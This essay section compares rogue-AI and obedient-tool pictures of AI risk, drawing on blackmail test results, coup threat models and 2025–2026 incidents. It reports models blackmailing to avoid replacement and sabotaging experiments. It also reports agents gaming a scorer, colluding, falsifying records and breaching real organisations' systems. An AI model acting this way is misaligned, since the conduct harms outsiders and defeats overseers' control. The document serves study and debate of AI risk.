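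| Model | Both pressures: blackmail | Threat only: blackmail | Goal conflict only: leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model resorted to blackmail, and there was a single leak.

The percentages do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary work. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make its own models misbehave and had closed off the honest alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach.

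### Anthropic blames the stories

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed Claude's blackmail behaviour came originally from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports. The headline of Leistner's (2026) Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out the word "believe".

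Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more careful account in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post behind the statement. They considered three possible causes: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had spilled over into it, or safety training had left a gap in which Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible, because safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. They hypothesise that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. They say that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction.

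The researchers offer two main pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that safety training had shaped. The researchers also trained models on new stories about AI that behaves well, and misbehaviour fell even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

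This shows that stories can reduce blackmail, but not that earlier stories caused it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that a lack of aspirin did not cause. Anthropic also tried a remedy without fiction, training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. If every successful remedy identified a cause, a lack of such conversations would also have caused the misbehaviour.

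A direct test would be to train two large models, identical except that one is trained without fiction about hostile AI, and put both through the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment comes closest, but it used small models and removed far more than fiction from the training data.

### Role-play, conflict or reward

The design of Anthropic's scenario could also have invited the behaviour. The emails put the affair and the planned replacement close together, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. A model trained to continue text might use the affair simply because such details usually matter later in a story.

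One result seems to count against role-play, though more strongly against deliberate play-acting than against the continuation of a familiar plot. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. A model that was deliberately playing along with a game should have done the reverse. But someone absorbed in a role does not keep saying that it is a role, and a model that recognised a test may also have inferred that the testers wanted good behaviour. The model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer.

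Even if the behaviour was role-play, an agent with a working email account could do real harm, because the executive would receive the same threat.

The conflict of goals clearly matters, since the misbehaviour stopped when the researchers removed both pressures. One of Transformer's readers, a science-fiction writer, argues that fictional and real AI both behave badly because avoiding shutdown is a sensible step toward almost any goal. This reasoning, called instrumental convergence, would apply even to a model that had never encountered a story about AI.

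The version with only the threat of replacement helps separate this explanation from imitation. An agent that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist a successor that will pursue that goal equally well. GPT-4.1 fits this description, since its blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the goal conflict was removed. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail 86% of the time. It may have been following a learned script about machines that fight for survival, but there are other possible explanations. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the successor's priorities, and others reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company.

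Fiction alone cannot explain the differences between models, which probably all learned from broadly similar web text. In the main version of the scenario, GPT-4o used blackmail in 15% of attempts and Claude Opus 4 in 96%. Other possible causes include the models' later training and Anthropic's tuning of the scenario on its own models.

Reward training is the remaining possible cause. A model sometimes learns to collect a reward without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the test that checks its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models could become misaligned more broadly under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training then made the models behave well in conversation but not when they acted as agents. The researchers eliminated the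 wider misalignment with documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. So reward training can teach a model to cheat, and what the model has read about cheats may determine what else it does.

Kutasov and colleagues doubt that rewards caused the blackmail, partly because alignment improved during further reward training. However, that training used exercises meant to make the model harmless, which would be expected to help. The result is little evidence about whether rewards for coding or other skills had done damage earlier. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off in a scaled-down run of alignment training. This supports the idea that safety training left a gap, but it does not show what filled it.

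It is also unclear how thoroughly the remedies work. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that researchers had trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The models generally seemed fine but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. A model that passes the blackmail test could have a similar hidden trigger. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but other failures in newer models. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs.

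A combination of these causes seems most likely. The conflict or threat sets off the behaviour, the layout of the scenario makes blackmail an obvious next step, and pretraining supplies ideas about how an AI acts. There is fairly good evidence that text about AI can influence a model, but only weak evidence that science fiction in particular was the main source of the blackmail.

### Using a film as a forecast after models have learned from it

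Amanda Gefter is more sceptical in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She argues that we can learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people. She opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and falsely told the worker that it had poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and cites transcripts of the experiment.

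Retellings of the blackmail tests are misleading in the same way if they leave out how much the researchers did to make blackmail the only option. But a story can reveal people's fears and also affect a model trained on it. People's expectations can affect a model's behavior even without training. Scientific American describes a study at the MIT Media Lab in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected.

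When *Terminator 2* came out in 1991, it was not evidence of how a real AI would respond to an attempt to switch it off, because its director, James Cameron, had never observed one. Since then, AI models have been trained on many descriptions of the film. If models pick up habits from such text, they are now somewhat more likely to resist shutdown, especially in a situation that resembles the plot. That possibility gives forecasters in 2026 a reason to consider the film that they did not have in 1991.

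That reason applies only to behavior a model can imitate. An agent can copy a threat or a lie from a screenplay, but reading one doesn't give it control of nuclear missiles. The technical literature on AI risk may also be a better guide than films to what models will imitate, since the deceptive persona that appeared in Claude 4 came from research transcripts.

Imitation also makes it harder to tell whether the writers understood AI, because a match between a model and a story is weaker evidence that they did if the story may have caused the match. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of behaving like the machine in a film if the writers were right about how machines pursue goals. If they were wrong, the chance is 5% for a model that never encountered the story and 40% for one that learned from it. A match in the first model has a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise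 someone's confidence in the writers from 10% to 57%. A match in the second has a ratio of only 1.5 and would raise it to 14%.

Companies can also change what models learn. Transformer describes proposals to filter out texts about AI villains, label them as bad examples during training, or add many stories about benevolent AI. If models trained in these ways stop resisting shutdown even when resistance would serve their goals, imitation was probably a large part of the problem. If they still resist, the films' depiction of AI resisting shutdown will have been accurate, but for a reason unrelated to imitation.

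## AI as an obedient tool in the hands of great powers

Some people would find AI that carries out its operators' every instruction at least as frightening as Skynet. An essay in the *Los Angeles Times*, which BrianK shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people work hard to make AI do only what humans want, when they should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want.

The argument has three steps:

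1. Capable AI will do what its operators ask.
2. Only a few states and companies will hold the most capable AI.
3. What happens therefore depends on what those states and companies want and how they compete with one another.

The third step follows only if the first two are true. If AI sometimes acts against its operators, the outcome also depends on what the AI does. If thousands of groups have equally capable AI, no small set of leaders decides the outcome.

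The conjunction rule applies to an argument about governments and companies as much as to a film plot, even though the argument sounds more sober.

### Obedient, reliable and good

An obedient system can still do its job badly. The National Interest's *Don't Tell Hollywood* describes a hypothetical robot arm that has to pick the red marbles out of a bucket but also picks a few blue ones. The arm is obedient but unreliable because it has a faulty sensor or a mistake in its program, and nobody would say that it had gone rogue.

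In a weapon, an error of this kind can kill people even if no machine disobeys. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because of user error and its combat system's poor interface. RAND warns that an AI system that overlooks important data could be worse than useless to a commander because it would give false confidence.

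An obedient, reliable system can also serve a bad purpose. If a government uses software to find its critics in millions of phone records, better software lets it arrest more of them.

"Obedient" is also ambiguous when several people can instruct the same system. For example, a company trains a model, an agency buys access to it, and an analyst at the agency types the requests. If the company has trained the model to refuse something the analyst asks for, the model cannot obey both. The first step of the argument therefore has to specify whose instructions the model follows.

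### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI might not need to act. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool presents it to the user along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is much better than a person at planning routes, but it displays the route and leaves the driving to the user.

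The proposal leaves decisions to people, but it does not ensure that they can judge the tool's advice. It works well for routes, because a driver can easily see when one leads into a lake. A plan to reorganise a country's power grid, however, might run to thousands of pages, and the officials who approved it might not understand it.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would displace tools because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. If an agent makes 1,000 small decisions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because agents can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to make.

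The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that people would automate a great deal but doubted that this required a single agent with lasting goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Such services could even improve AI itself. People would then have superhuman performance at every task without a machine that pursued its own plans. But customers often want a finished result, such as a factory that runs itself, and they may connect many bounded services into something that behaves like an agent. A dictator could also use bounded services, so Drexler's proposal supports the first step of the argument more than it makes the outcome safe.

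In his Understanding AI article, Lee replies to Branwen by separating tactical choices from strategic ones. Self-driving software can't ask permission each time it turns the wheel, but the passenger can choose the destination. Waymo's software sometimes crosses a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle, while the company's employees, or more traditional programs, decide which customers to pick up and how much to charge. If only five of the agent's 1,000 decisions are strategic, approving just those five takes two and a half minutes instead of eight hours.

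Branwen was right that companies would want agents, which by 2026 were writing most of the code at Anthropic. Lee's division describes much of this work accurately, since people still set the goals. However, a tactical choice can have serious consequences. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a step in a task that people had set. Lee's rule would have prevented this only if someone had anticipated such a step and required approval for it.

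The claim that AI is an obedient tool describes most of what current systems do, but not everything. For more capable systems than those in use, it is a prediction, and it assumes that developers will solve at least the part of alignment that concerns obedience. People who fear rogue AI doubt this. Anyone who thinks obedient AI is the likelier danger needs a reason to expect developers to succeed. Distrust of governments is not such a reason, because a government can be untrustworthy whether or not its AI obeys it.

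### How few the holders will be

The main reason to expect only a few actors to control advanced AI is its cost. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, says in an interview excerpted in *News You Can Use* (2025) that the chips for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He finds it "surprisingly plausible" that a tiny group, or even one person, could gain extreme control over how AI is built and used. RAND observes that computing power, AI companies and university departments are concentrated in the existing superpowers, so middle powers are unlikely to use AI to leap ahead. It expects the United States and China to set the conditions that smaller countries face, although a country such as Taiwan can create a bottleneck through its semiconductor industry.

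Export controls are meant to narrow the group further. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If the controls work, they widen the gap between the two leading powers. But they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would weaken the controls over time.

Open-weight models are the best evidence against the second step. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a small state that cannot afford to train a leading model could download a similar one a few months later.

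But actors with similarly good models can still differ greatly in power. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a small state can run a thousand copies of an equally good one, the company can do a thousand times as much work. Companies may also use their best models internally before releasing them, in which case comparing released models understates their lead. And most open-weight models come from companies with large computing budgets, and these companies could stop publishing them.

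The lag could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. If a leader who is four months ahead starts to progress five times as fast and everyone else's pace stays the same, the leader will make 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace in a year, while the others make 12. Its lead will grow from 4 months to 52. The lead would grow less if the others could copy the leader's methods or use its published models in their own research.

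The second step is thus more plausible for some uses of AI than for others. Watching an entire population or running an army takes a great many copies of an AI, which few organisations could afford, but writing malicious code or helping to design a biological weapon might take only one. RAND warns that AI could greatly strengthen non-state armed groups, a danger the three-step argument leaves out.

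### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the question of whether states or companies control AI became a practical one. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had begun using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The two signed a $200 million contract that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September 2025, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

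In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each restriction. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Better technology would therefore weaken his objection to the weapons, but it would also make the surveillance more effective.

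Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei replied in effect that the law permits more than Parnell implied. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. The dispute was thus about who decides on legal uses that the supplier thinks are wrong or unsafe.

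The strongest argument for the Pentagon is accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* holds that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the American people. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology may also cause a military operation to fail without intending sabotage. Supporters of the restrictions can answer that a company is normally free to refuse a contract, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

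On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The announcements were much broader than the letter that followed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter covered only the direct use of Claude in contracts with the department.

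Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The table is based on Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the government used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
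| What counts as a risk | Mainly sabotage or other malicious conduct by an adversary | Disruption or manipulation by "any person", on the majority's reading |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Claim of retaliation for free speech | Accepted | Rejected |

The appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the majority opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. According to PJ Media, the requests involved threat assessments, classified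 documents and intercepted material that described violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later fixed these problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

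The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the two much narrower restrictions Anthropic describes.

So far, the dispute suggests that a company can withhold its own model but cannot keep capable AI from a state that has other suppliers. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's fast-tracked move to Anthropic's competitors. The state's power over the company also had limits. Despite the designation, Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company years, rather than months, ahead of its competitors would have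 much more leverage, but a government might then try to force it to cooperate. Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

A columnist in Business Day compared the dispute to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The comparison fits worries about autonomous weapons but not surveillance, where the danger is that the software will do exactly what the government asks. It also leaves out the Pentagon's complaint that Claude might refuse a lawful order.

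### When a leader no longer needs people

The third step of the argument would matter less if powerful people still needed many others to cooperate with them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. Its summary notes that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

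Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The probability that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI takes over the work of 15 of them, only five people have to obey, and the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If AI replaces all 20, no commander is left to refuse. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a few early refusals can persuade the rest to refuse. Copies of one AI model would probably all respond alike, so plotters would have to secure the obedience of only one model.

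Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. First, the leaders of an institution, such as a president or the head of an AI company, could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. Second, a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday work until that person called on it. If companies used it to train later models, those models might inherit the loyalty. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

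In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson describes three ways someone might use AI to seize power. Plotters could take over the automated forces of an existing army. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks one at a time, without any single event that looked like a coup.

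Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber attack. No coup using such AI has happened, so their case rests on a proposed mechanism, as the case for instrumental convergence does, and needs the same scrutiny. AI may not replace people as easily as they suppose. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that war supplies poor data and requires constant judgement about aims, so AI could make people more important to armies, not less. If so, a leader will need loyal officers for a long time. But a coup might not require AI that can win a foreign war. AI that can guard a few buildings, monitor opponents and keep the payroll running might be enough.

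### Rivals with a reason to attack

A leader who controls obedient AI may still face opposition from other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would not let one state gain lasting dominance through AI. They would have reason to stop the project because an obedient AI could let its owner dominate them, and one that escaped control could threaten everyone.

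If a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could spy on it, then sabotage the training of its model through cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb its data centres. Expecting this should deter a state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

The argument depends heavily on what rivals believe. Let p be the chance they give the project of producing a disaster for them, L the loss they would suffer, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and c the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. They have reason to attack if

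p × s × L > c

Suppose the loss is 100, sabotage works 40% of the time, and it costs 10. At p = 50%, the expected benefit of sabotage is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an attack is worthwhile. At p = 20%, the benefit is only 8, so the rival waits. A state that hides its progress could keep its rivals' estimate too low until it is too late for them to act, while boasting about a mediocre project could provoke an unnecessary attack. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and its owner could then move it underground or spread it over many sites.

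Rivalry could also push states to use AI they cannot control, which would make the first step of the argument false. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would favour machines without strict safety rules. One of Lee's readers claims that an AI military command would "decimate" adversaries that kept people in charge.

In a hypothetical war between two equally strong states, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one removes human approval from its weapons, it can act faster, so its chance rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. Each state does better by removing approval, whatever the other does. Once both have done so, each is back at 50%, but both now also run the risk that their weapons will start or escalate a war by mistake, a result that neither wanted and that doesn't require any machine to rebel.

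RAND describes a similar pressure on drones. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so the obvious countermeasure is a drone that can finish the attack alone, even though most militaries insist that a person will always decide whether to use a weapon.

States also have good reasons to resist this pressure. A weapon they cannot control gives them little advantage, and a dictator who fears his own generals is unlikely to trust a machine he does not understand. The pressure is greatest when a system performs well in almost every test and fails only in rare situations, because states can then see the benefits but not the danger.

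### Where the remedies conflict

The obedient tool and the rogue machine can both be real dangers. Different systems could go wrong in different ways, and a single system could obey for years before it stopped. The first danger could also lead to the second. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it. The commenter concedes that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

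Another commenter, replying to BrianK's post, objects to the idea that only one danger can be the "real" one. Guaranteeing that an AI will be compassionate to animals, for instance, requires being able to guarantee something about its behaviour. Obedience, or something close to it, is therefore part of the solution to uncontrolled AI, but it is also what would let great powers use AI as a tool.

Some remedies help against both people who use AI to seize power and AI that pursues its own goals. Davidson and colleagues call for independent audits of AI models for secret loyalties, and a method that detects a hidden loyalty to a person might also detect a hidden goal of the model's own. They also call for more government oversight of leading AI projects, which could expose negligent developers as well as people plotting to seize power.

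Other remedies conflict with each other. Someone who mainly fears rogue AI may want only a few closely guarded projects, since every additional developer could make a fatal mistake. For the same reason, they may oppose releasing open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. But a small group seeking exclusive control would also need AI development to be limited to a few guarded projects. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Companies can share access without publishing the weights, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. An international "off switch" of the kind MIRI proposes raises the same difficulty, because whoever controlled it would have great power over everyone else's AI.

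The conflict over refusal is harder to resolve. To guard against rogue AI, developers want a model that accepts correction and does not act against its operators on its own judgement. But they also want it to refuse illegal orders, even from the president, to guard against a coup. It then has to judge which orders are illegal, and it may judge wrongly. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic shows how a government may respond to a model that refuses, even when the supplier has stated its restrictions openly.

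One compromise is to let a model refuse an order, such as one to help with a coup, but never resist being shut down, retrained or replaced. That would protect a country only if the plotters did not control the retraining and could not quickly find another model that would obey.

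## How both pictures compare with AI systems in use

People who expect Skynet and people who expect an obedient tool disagree about who starts a harmful act and why, how suddenly it happens, and who can stop it. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide a first, rough check on both views.

In the Skynet picture, the machine wants to survive, so it attacks almost as soon as people try to switch it off. They can then stop it only by winning a war. In the obedient-tool picture, a person in a government or company gives the machine an order in pursuit of power, profit or an advantage over a rival. The harm spreads as fast as that person wants and continues until that person or a strong enough opponent stops it.

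The argument from instrumental convergence predicts less than *The Terminator* depicts. An agent that sought access or resources only to finish its task would support the argument, though it would look nothing like the film.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the activity.

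Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

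To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into a program. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they held back because they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place the check they expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

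"Expected" here refers to what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not fully explain what they did. But this account is closer to Wiener's example of a war machine that wins a badly scored game by its rules, and nothing in it resembles hatred of people or a fight for survival.

Nobody ordered the attack either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. A defender of the obedient-tool picture could answer that people supplied both the aim and the means, because OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had removed the safeguards. That is partly right, but METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

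An earlier incident also counts against blaming the hacking task, because it happened during a task that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried and failed to break into a shared service to reach the internet.

The agents' cooperation would have surprised Lee, who thought people could turn to other AI systems for help against a dangerous one. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves into teams. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to collect information for the others. METR's team used AI for help, as Lee would have suggested, because there were too many long transcripts for three people to read, but it described these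 assistants as "often-unreliable".

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. Instrumental convergence gives reason to expect some concealment, since an agent that wants a passing score benefits if nobody can see how it got the score.

### Two months of warnings

The attack came after weeks of warning signs. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used information from such notes to reach the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

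On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the shared service unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and added protections. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board on 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

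Brooks predicted in 2017 that people would live with annoying machines before they met dangerous ones, and would adapt. In OpenAI's case, his prediction about the order of events held up better than his confidence that people would use the time well. The company had a period of smaller trouble first, but it lasted two months, not years. OpenAI adapted by closing the route the agents had used, but they found another within days.

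OpenAI never lost the ability to turn the agents off, and in early July it stopped their activity by taking one service offline. During the later attack, the people who could have stopped the agents did not know what was happening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

### Real targets in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500.

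According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the three models involved wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-in.

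Of the films people cite, *WarGames* is the closest to this case, because its computer cannot tell a game from a real war. The model was told to break into a practice target and mistook a real one for part of the exercise. A perfectly obedient model could have made the same mistake. These incidents are therefore good evidence that a mistake in setting up a test can harm outsiders, but weak evidence that models rebel.

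A third case came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knew, caused no real-world harm.

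Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions. AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards and given the agents internet access on purpose, and it listed these conditions among the possible causes. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI asking people to interpret the results "with caution and nuance" and notes that neither model was on sale in the form AISI tested.

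Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, though both cases involved Mythos 5. The rates differ partly because AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's three incidents were successful break-ins. AISI had also deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Neither rate is a good guide to how often an AI agent would do such a thing in an office.

### People giving the orders

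The clearest match for the obedient-tool picture is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation.

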